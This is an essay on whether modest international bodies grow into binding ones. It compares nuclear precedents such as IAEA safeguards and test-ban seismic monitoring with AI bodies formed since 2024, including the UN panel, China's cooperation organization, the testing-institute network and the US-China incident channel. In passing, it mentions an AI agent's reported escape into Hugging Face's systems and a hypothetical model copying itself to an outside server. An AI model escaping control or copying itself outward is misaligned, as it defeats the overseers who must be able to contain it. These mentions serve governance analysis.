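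| Task planned in 1953 | Situation by 1957 |
|---|---|
| Take in American and Soviet bomb material until neither side had enough for a knock-out blow | The superpowers would not make it work |
| Distribute scarce nuclear material for generating electricity | Material was plentiful, and competitive nuclear power was years away |
| Apply safeguards, meaning checks that the material stayed in peaceful use | The agency had no safeguards system and nothing to check |
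| Serve as a clearing-house for secret technical information | A United Nations conference in 1955 had made most of it public |

The agency kept busy by helping developing countries and promoting radioisotopes. At first, this technical work did not calm the agency's politics, as it should have if Mitrany was right about habits of cooperation. The governing board met six or seven times in 1958, for a week at a time, and argued over matters such as who should represent China. A senior United Nations official remarked that the Cold War raged more fiercely there than at the United Nations itself.

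Safeguards were slow to develop. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) recounts that the American, British and Canadian leaders publicly suggested them in November 1945. The agency adopted its first rules in 1961, for small reactors only, and carried out its first inspection in Norway in 1962. The Kennedy administration then set out to have the agency take over the checks the United States had been making on its own nuclear exports. Many buyers were reluctant, and Washington mostly tried to persuade rather than threaten them. American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963. Between 1964 and 1971 the agency launched two much more comprehensive systems, the later one to serve the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The board's meetings fell to two a year, each lasting two days.

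The superpowers had their own reasons to agree to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the superpowers gave security guarantees to states that complied and threatened states that did not. An institution did grow from modest functions into binding ones, but it bound weaker states on behalf of stronger ones. Its inspections fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers kept their own weapons programs outside inspection.

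The IAEA's existence probably saved the superpowers several years, and may have made their 1968 agreement easier to reach because an inspector was already available. Without the agency, they would still have wanted to stop proliferation, but they would have needed another inspector that both could accept. American inspectors would not have suited Moscow, and neither would those of Euratom, the Western European atomic energy body, even though Euratom had devised a safeguards system before the IAEA did. A new agency would have taken time to build. The IAEA needed four years to adopt its first rules and fourteen to reach comprehensive ones, though much of that delay was political.

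The IAEA's safeguards grew because the superpowers wanted them. Its statute also allows the agency to store bomb material and recruit guards for it, but by 1987 those clauses were, in Fischer's phrase, "long-forgotten". Storage would have reduced the superpowers' own arsenals, and it never began. Both functions belonged to the same body, with the same members and founding date, so the quality of the institution cannot explain the difference. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the realists than the Baruch Plan.

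Two later episodes reflect better on the agency. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, its members took only five months to adopt conventions on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and helping the countries they affect. Negotiators worked from voluntary guidelines that agency experts had drafted a year or two earlier. Then, after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside the sites it had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Both changes followed a shock, as Leicht would predict, but they also came through an organization that had people and texts ready, which supports the argument from readiness.

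The IAEA has never acquired enforcement power, and a review of Roehrlich's book by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) points out that it has no authority to punish offenders. Patrick Roberts (2012), in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, argues that more money and better technology for inspections will not help unless countries confront what to do once the agency finds a violation. Even so, SIPRI's *Safeguarding the Atom* (1985) describes IAEA safeguards as the first and, at that time, only attempt to verify an arms control agreement by systematic on-site inspection. International inspectors were visiting plants that remained under national control, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 had unanimously rejected. This arrangement worked better than they expected largely because it did not try to restrain the two main rivals.

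### Seismologists ahead of a treaty

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. In about seven weeks they agreed on a worldwide network of up to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships. A defender of function-first design might hope for this kind of technical consensus between rivals on a sensitive military subject.

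The consensus did not last. American underground tests that autumn suggested the network would have more trouble telling explosions from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The United States wanted to revise the conclusions, the Soviet Union saw this as an excuse, and the argument turned into the bargaining over inspection numbers described earlier. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, so governments never built the network. Siracusa notes in *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime* that there was still no comprehensive ban early in the twenty-first century.

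Scientists went on preparing for a nuclear test ban. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both blocs. The group had no authority to negotiate a ban. It worked out how countries could pool and analyze seismic records, then tried its methods in three large exercises that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Countries gave up little in almost every respect by taking part. They already shared earthquake records for science, and they could detect underground explosions abroad from their own territory, so the conflict between inspection and secrecy hardly arose.

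Governments negotiated a comprehensive nuclear test ban from 1994 to 1996. Experts had already been running a trial version of a global monitoring network, so the negotiators did not have to ask whether one was feasible. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations, of which 170 are seismic. The others listen for explosions in the ocean and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material.

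The treaty is still not in force. All 44 named states must ratify it first, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. A preparatory commission in Vienna operates the monitoring network anyway, and its stations detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. This monitoring exposes few secrets and constrains nobody. The treaty's on-site inspections are more intrusive, and after thirty years they still cannot begin until it takes effect.

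Changes in interests explain the timing of the negotiations better than the seismologists' progress does. The Cold War had ended, and the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 1,700 tests between them, so they had less to lose by giving up testing than a newcomer did. India refused to sign a treaty that left the existing arsenals in place. The expert group contributed by having a network available when the leading governments wanted one. In the readiness calculation, the group had spent eighteen years preparing for an opening when the negotiations began. An official who reviewed the group after ten years could reasonably have recommended closing it.

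The network also gives governments shared data that they can use to judge foreign tests for themselves. The United States had long monitored those tests on its own, but other governments had little reason to take its word. An AI body that published trustworthy evidence about an incident could help middle powers in the same way, even if Washington and Beijing already knew what had happened.

### Binding limits without a body

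The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set binding limits on battleships without growing out of a modest institution or creating a permanent one. It allowed the United States and Britain equal tonnage, Japan three-fifths as much as either, and France and Italy about a third as much each. The limits required deep cuts, and the signatories scrapped dozens of ships they had built or started.

As Leicht argues, the powers signed only when their interests had shifted. The bargaining also went as realists would expect. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but the American delegation held out for 60 because American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables and knew Tokyo would accept that. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. The negotiators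 arranged this issue linkage without the help of a standing organization.

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the naval competition moved to cruisers. Britain, Japan and the United States agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930, but at the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. A permanent inspectorate might have caught some of Japan's secret violations earlier, but it would probably not have kept Japan in the treaty, because Japanese leaders by then openly rejected an inferior ratio.

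Both the signing and the collapse therefore support the realists' argument. The treaty also shows that rivals can sometimes agree to deep limits without first building trust through smaller functions. Leicht adds that many temporary treaties have prepared the way for broader institutions. If that is common, binding rules may lead to standing bodies about as often as the reverse.

### The bodies that nobody remembers

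The cases look tidy when sorted by whether the leading states wanted binding rules and whether a modest body already existed:

| | The leading states wanted the rules | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| A modest body existed | IAEA safeguards from 1963; the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s | IAEA storage of bomb material; the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission |
| No such body existed | The Washington Naval Treaty | The control authority of the Baruch Plan |

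Agreements appear in both rows, but only in the left-hand column. The pattern is partly circular, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that interests decide everything. It is easy to infer from a treaty that the leading states wanted it. The test is fair only where evidence about their interests comes from another source, such as Stalin's files or the British budget. The table also records only whether states reached an agreement, so it would not show any effect an early body might have on how soon they reach it or how well it works.

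The choice of cases is another difficulty, because historians write far more about bodies that grew than about those that did not. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission began as a forum for discussion and could have become something larger, but it is now remembered mostly for Baruch's speech. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an online essay of June 2026, mentions that the United Nations dissolved it in 1952. Bodies that survive may not grow either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Conference on Disarmament and its predecessors produced a major agreement every few years for decades and then none for more than a quarter of a century. It kept its members and continued to meet throughout.

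Suppose that states set up forty modest bodies, that political openings came for ten of them, and that eight of those ten acquired binding powers. Someone who studied only the eight successes would find a modest beginning every time, although the success rate across all forty is 20 percent. Neither figure shows whether the early bodies helped, which would require a comparison with ten similar openings where no body existed. If eight of those openings also led to binding rules, the early bodies made no difference, but if only three did, having a body ready more than doubled the chance.

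That comparison is hard to make, because an opening that came to nothing leaves little evidence. An early body may also help to create its own opening. The seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976 advised their governments, and some may have made a test ban seem more practical. If so, their work helped to change their governments' interests. Four cases cannot separate these possibilities. They are most useful against the extreme claims. The IAEA and the test-ban network show that early work can be valuable, and the Baruch Plan shows that good design does not make rivals agree.

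### From uranium to software

Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, it advances quickly and unpredictably, companies do most of the development, and governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can be valuable without a close resemblance, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, provides warnings about approaches that fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

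This is a good defense of nuclear history as a source of ideas. It is less useful for predicting whether a small AI body will grow, because a prediction needs the same causes to be at work. As Hatz notes, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recognize how little one can infer from a single case. Their study of 1944 to 1951 found that radical plans for international control can win broad support. But the Baruch Plan had ten votes and still failed, so broad support is not enough when a superpower doesn't vote in favor.

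Disagreement about AI's dangers may matter less than it seems. In 1946, almost everyone accepted that atomic bombs were terrible, but the great powers could not agree on who should give up what.

The American government owned the atomic plants in 1946 and could offer to transfer them, but today it would first have to compel companies to hand over their data centers or models. Private ownership does not rule out inspection, however. IAEA inspectors visit privately owned nuclear plants because governments have agreed to let them in and made the owners cooperate.

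Software is a more serious obstacle. Nuclear safeguards depend heavily on accounting, which shows that uranium is missing when a plant holds less than its books record. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so the same kind of accounting would not detect it. Several works in Hatz's review therefore concentrate on chips. In one, Sastry and colleagues caution that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. In another, Baker is more hopeful. He thinks verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that states focus on hardware and develop the methods and institutions in advance. If he is right, that would be a strong reason to begin technical work early.

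Test-ban monitoring is the most favorable precedent for such work, but also the one that depends most on physics. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the government that set it off cooperates. A large training run sends no comparable signal abroad, so AI monitors would probably need access to data centers or special hardware inside them, and would face the secrecy problem that the seismologists mostly escaped.

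The difference in speed may be even greater. An explosion in 1996 produced the same kinds of waves as one in 1976, so twenty years of preparation was still useful. AI changes within months, so a test of dangerous abilities could be obsolete before a second government had approved it. Hatz similarly suggests that the most relevant historical analogy may change faster than scholars can study it.

In the earlier readiness calculation, being ready for an opening was worth 30. If the body's methods lose half their value every year and nobody updates them, that falls to 3.75 after three years. With a 0.1 chance of an opening, the expected benefit is then about 0.38, less than the body's cost of 1. Emergency contacts and records of chip ownership should go out of date more slowly than tests of particular models, but they still need updating as officials change jobs and companies sell their hardware.

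## Which AI institutions states have built, and which view explains them

The AI bodies that governments have set up since 2024 show which functions the leading states have accepted so far, and in which forums. This evidence can help decide between the competing views where their predictions differ. The bodies are still too new to show whether modest functions grow into binding ones.

### Where the predictions differ

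| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers serve their own interests | The United States and China refuse limits and favor forums that they lead | Either accepts a real limit on its own frontier AI |
| States fight over who gains | They dispute who runs a body, even when all want its work done | A leading state accepts a rival's forum because the forum does the job well |
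| Rules without enforcement power are shallow | Agreements between the leading states require little of them | They keep a demanding rule that carries no penalty |
| Rivals can agree on some functions | They accept work that reveals and constrains little, and refuse the rest | A leading state opposes a function that would cost it almost nothing |
| Low-cost functions can come before trust | Modest bodies appear between rivals that still distrust each other | Such bodies never start work, or soon lapse |
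| Meaningful governance is a reaction | Serious agreements follow an event that brings interests into line | A serious agreement without such an event |

Realists and defenders of function-first design would both have expected the United States and China to accept an alert channel and refuse an inspectorate. Their predictions differ when a function demands very little of states but belongs to a forum that one of the leading states does not control. Defenders would expect that state to join the forum or ignore it because the burden is so small, while realists think it may oppose the forum anyway because it lacks control.

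The existing bodies are useful for this test because different states lead them. Four of them stood as follows in early December 2026:

| | Mandate | Members | Powers | Conduct of the great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Assess the evidence every year; discuss it among governments | 40 experts on the panel; 193 states in the dialogue | None over states | The United States voted against the panel; China wants the UN at the center |
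| World AI Cooperation Organization | Widen access to AI and build capacity in poorer countries | 29 signatories; open to any state | Mostly unspecified before the signing | China proposed it and plans to host it |
| Network of national AI institutes | Develop and compare ways of testing models | Nine countries and the European Union at its founding | None; joint work is voluntary | The United States launched it; China was not a founding member |
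| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Exchange views on risks and benefits; warn of incidents | Two | None; no published rule on when to send a warning | Both agreed to it while competing over chips |

### A panel that Washington voted against

UN members committed in 2024 to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025 without a vote. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes their first results. The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. They presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at a two-day meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance attended by governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

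The panel matches what function-first designers asked for in several ways. Klein and Patrick had suggested that such a body describe AI without recommending policies, and the panel's chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. The panel reports every year, so it avoids the delays of the IPCC. It is also separate from the forum where governments negotiate, a separation that Morrow's argument about distribution and information would support.

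The United States opposed the panel anyway. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. For the Geneva dialogue, the United States sent a working-level adviser from the White House science office, whose speech emphasized economic growth and AI adoption.

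This is a problem for defenders who think that how much a function requires states to give up explains whether rivals accept it. The panel cannot inspect a data center or restrict a model, and it works from mostly public evidence. An incident channel with China could reveal far more, yet the United States agreed to one seven months after voting against the panel. The choice of forum probably mattered more than how much the United States had to give up. In a two-party channel, it decides what to say and can stop whenever it likes, but in the General Assembly it has one vote of 193, and a modest panel could become the basis for rules it does not want.

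However, the American position had changed quickly. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI. Over the next two years, American power relative to China's changed much less than American policy did, so a theory that starts from the distribution of power cannot by itself explain the reversal. The new administration's general dislike of international organizations is a simpler explanation. Leicht would add that governments become more protective of AI as they learn how much it matters, which may also be true.

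The vote did not stop the panel, because no state has a veto in the General Assembly. Realists can say that Washington had little reason to fight harder against a body with no power. The panel's own report helps explain why. According to the report, about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15 percent is in China. The other 191 UN members have around a tenth, so almost any rule they agreed on would leave most frontier AI unaffected.

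Governments with no frontier developers and few experts may still find the panel useful, because they can now cite an assessment that neither the US government nor any company wrote. Test-ban monitoring similarly gave smaller states their own evidence about nuclear explosions. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, some participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it too abstract.

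The panel's mandate lasts three years, and the dialogue is authorized to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Rational design theorists would explain these short mandates as a way to stay flexible while the technology is uncertain. Realists would say that governments keep mandates short so that they can easily let the bodies lapse. Both explanations fit, so the mandates alone give no reason to prefer either.

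### An organization with an open door

China has supported the UN and started an organization of its own. At a September 2026 press conference, a foreign ministry spokesman called for a central UN role in AI governance and said that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Premier Li Qiang had proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its intended headquarters. Tanner and colleagues count twenty-nine countries that signed the agreement to establish it a year later.

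Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, mapped the proposal a month before the signing. They compared it with fourteen other AI instruments and institutions, and scored what each one stressed as 0, 0.5 or 1 on several principles. They then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A high score means that a body emphasizes sovereignty and development, and a low one that it emphasizes rights and safety. The scores can run from −2 to +3. Guey and colleagues also scored how strongly each body emphasizes closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and how much of its machinery exists, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Four of their fifteen cases are enough to show the pattern:

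| Body or instrument | Who can join | Orientation | Emphasis on closing the gap (0–2) | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0 | 3 |

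Guey and colleagues conclude that the Chinese proposal would fill a gap. They argue that no established multilateral body is both open to all states, whatever their political values, and focused first on development. They describe the proposal as competitive regime creation, Morse and Keohane's term for dissatisfied states building new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones.

The evidence for an empty position is weaker than it looks. China's 2023 initiative on AI governance scored +1.5, which put it in the same supposedly empty corner as the new organization. UNESCO's recommendation fell outside at +1.0, but half a point is the smallest step the scoring allows. Guey and colleagues also based the new organization's scores on China's own founding statement, whereas they based several of the others on negotiated legal texts. They acknowledge that this is a problem because founding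 statements tend to promise something to everyone.

Their scores also support a more realist argument than the one they make. A function-first explanation is that poorer countries lacked help with AI and China offered to supply it. But the UN bodies are open to the same states and got the same top score for emphasizing closing the gap. On these measures, the new organization differs from the UN's mainly in giving less weight to rights and safety. China also founded and hosts it. If China only wanted poorer countries to get help, it could have put its money and effort into the UN bodies that it says should be central.

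Defenders could fairly reply that a discussion forum does not train engineers or build data centers, and governments want such help. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An organization that offers access to AI without political conditions should therefore appeal to many governments. Whether it provides that access depends on its funding and voting rules, which were undefined when Guey and colleagues wrote.

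The United States has been building a separate coalition. Thirty-four other countries signed its statement on AI and economic growth in June 2026, at a summit of Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative. In November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about another American agreement, this one with nine countries on AI supply chains. The spokeswoman answered that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China's own organization is more open than such circles, but a state can also use an open organization to compete.

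None of this yet resembles Gruber's account, in which countries join an institution because exclusion would hurt them. A country loses little by staying out of the Chinese organization, because the organization has not begun to distribute anything scarce. For now, its 29 signatories have probably gained some bargaining power, since each can point to an alternative when Washington sets terms for American chips.

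### Testers under a new name

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with friendly governments in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Government testers were to compare their methods, run joint exercises and agree on how to interpret the results, but they could not order companies to do anything.

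Governments soon dropped the word "safety" from the names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Department also tasked it with helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

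The new name describes a narrower purpose. Governments can compare ways of measuring what a model does without agreeing on how safe it should be, and this let the Trump administration stay in a network that its predecessor had created. The measurement work survived a change of government that might have ended a network committed to common safety rules, which is good evidence for sorting institutions by function.

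The same history is also consistent with the realist view. A shared method of measurement can become a market standard, and the American center has been told to ensure that American standards prevail. In July 2026, a Chinese state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched an initiative for organizations worldwide to pool their testing methods and benchmarks. Both powers evidently want international cooperation on testing, but each has started its own version, as Krasner's work on communications would suggest.

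American testing has also moved closer to the security services. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, as it had already done with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, however, an executive order set up a classified process for designating the most capable models and asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and gave CAISI's parent body only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not explain how this access would connect to CAISI's tests.

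If the most important results are classified, American testers will have less to share, even with allies. The network could continue comparing methods for ordinary risks while governments keep the tests that matter most for security to themselves.

### Washington and Beijing start to talk

The agreements between the United States and China are the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks that rivalry rules out cooperation. On May 19, 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would begin an official dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confirmed the talks in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were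 hard to agree on with a competitor. Bessent wanted a protocol on good practice to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

In September, the two governments added the incident channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both the dialogue and the channel but kept the term "AI". China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

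The channel still has no published rules. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The only contacts on record are the two senior officials whom Yang described. The governments have not published a threshold either, so it is unclear whether a model that copied itself to an outside server for ten minutes would warrant an alert.

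Chinese commentators had expected the November talks to settle such questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. It also proposed some response when a government failed to report.

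That last proposal would turn the option to send warnings into a duty, with consequences for silence. A government loses little by accepting the option, but the duty would oblige it to reveal failures it would rather hide. The duty would also weigh more heavily on the United States, because most frontier developers are American and would presumably have more of the reportable incidents. A voluntary channel suits the United States and a binding one might suit China, so even this modest function involves a conflict over who gains.

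### Four accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, on the sidelines of a regional economic summit in Shenzhen. They talked for an hour, and reports differ on what they agreed about AI.

The official Chinese account is the most cautious. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This was Xi's appeal, and Xinhua does not present it as a joint decision. The readout does record an agreement to draft an action plan for relations in general. A longer Chinese-language account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation.

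In an interview the next day, Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He is the official responsible for the dialogue, so his statement is good evidence of how Washington understands the conversation. But the Chinese readouts contain no such pledge.

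Other outlets gave opposite accounts. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) emphasized Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement that neither the Chinese readouts nor Bessent's interview supports. Trump may have used words that a reporter could take for an agreement, since he had also said in May that he wanted some guardrails. Even so, "minimum guardrails" overstates what the official accounts contain.

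Bessent's version also contains two rules of very different strength. The stronger rule requires humans to take part in any military decision that an AI system makes, so a drone could not choose a target without a person. The weaker rule requires them only to take part in launching a major operation, so the same drone could choose hundreds of targets after a general approved the attack. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war by itself, so both would give up almost nothing by accepting the weaker rule. The stronger rule would affect weapons that both may want, and an outsider could hardly check whether a person had approved each decision.

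By November 28, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The readouts also don't make clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

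### Whether an incident came first

The dates are relevant to Leicht's distinction between governance before and after a crisis. The two governments agreed to talk in May, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and added the channel in September. Bessent mentioned the jump in Mythos's abilities when he explained the talks. Judging from his remarks, the trigger was a demonstration of what AI could do and a fear that criminals or terrorists would get hold of it.

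If only actual harm counts as a crisis, the dialogue came before one, and defenders of early institutions can cite it as support. The OpenAI agent's escape into Hugging Face's systems is an obvious candidate for what prompted the September channel. But neither the White House wording quoted by Yonhap nor Xinhua's announcement mentions the escape, and Bessent had given a different reason for talking in May.

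If a frightening demonstration counts too, the reactive account fits quite well. Nothing like Mythos preceded the 2024 dialogue in Geneva, which ended without a joint statement or project. The 2026 talks followed Mythos and produced at least a channel. But these are only two cases, and Trump's personal interest in a deal with Xi could also explain the difference. Counting demonstrations also makes the reactive account hard to refute, because AI companies now announce alarming new abilities several times a year, and almost any agreement will follow one.

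Leicht's claim is about meaningful governance, so a phone line with no published staff or thresholds is a poor counterexample, whatever came before it.

### Facts that separate the views

A fact helps to choose between two theories only if it was more likely under one than the other. Suppose a reader gives even odds to two simplified theories, one that cost decides what leading states accept and one that control does. If the reader thinks an incident channel had an 80 percent chance under the cost theory and a 70 percent chance under the control theory, learning of the channel multiplies the odds in favor of the cost theory by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, which barely changes them. If American opposition to the UN panel had a 30 percent chance under the cost theory and a 60 percent chance under the control theory, learning of it halves those odds. Together, the two facts lower the probability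 of the cost theory from 50 percent to about 36 percent. The numbers are invented, and the truth is surely some mixture of the two theories, but the example shows why an event that gets more attention can be weaker evidence.

Much of what states have done since 2024 is like the channel in this example. None of the four bodies can compel a leading state to do anything. Both sides expected this, realists because they think powerful states refuse constraint, and defenders of function-first design because they think governments start with what is easy. The spread of overlapping forums fits the realist account of rivalry, but Roberts and colleagues, and Klein and Patrick, expected it too. Bessent's pledge on military AI fits all of these views if it means only that people will decide when to start a war.

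The channel and the dialogue count against the strong claim that rivals this suspicious of each other will agree on nothing. Looser talk of an AI arms race often implies that claim, but Mearsheimer never made it and allowed for deals between rivals. The talks also survived a serious dispute when the Commerce Department moved to restrict chips in foreign data centers three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said in an interview that the pledge on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. Defenders had argued that states could separate functions in roughly this way.

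American opposition to the UN panel is evidence against the defenders, because it shows that a leading state can reject even a function that requires little sacrifice if it objects to the body performing it. China's decision to found a new organization while praising the UN also suggests that states value leading a forum apart from the work it does. A proposer who ranked functions only by secrecy, expense and loss of power would have missed both factors. The speed of the American reversal is hard for structural realism to explain, since elections changed American policy toward the UN, the safety institutes and China faster than power shifted between the states.

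The channel is harder to interpret because it came out of a summit that also extended a tariff truce, advanced tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and included Chinese purchases of American coal. China may have accepted the channel for its own sake, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, or as a small part of a larger bargain. Both governments describe AI safety as a shared interest, as they would in either case. In The Straits Times, Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings, but the same speech covered tariff cuts, farm purchases and investment. If the channel was part of the bargain, China could suspend it when the tariff truce ends on January 10, 2027.
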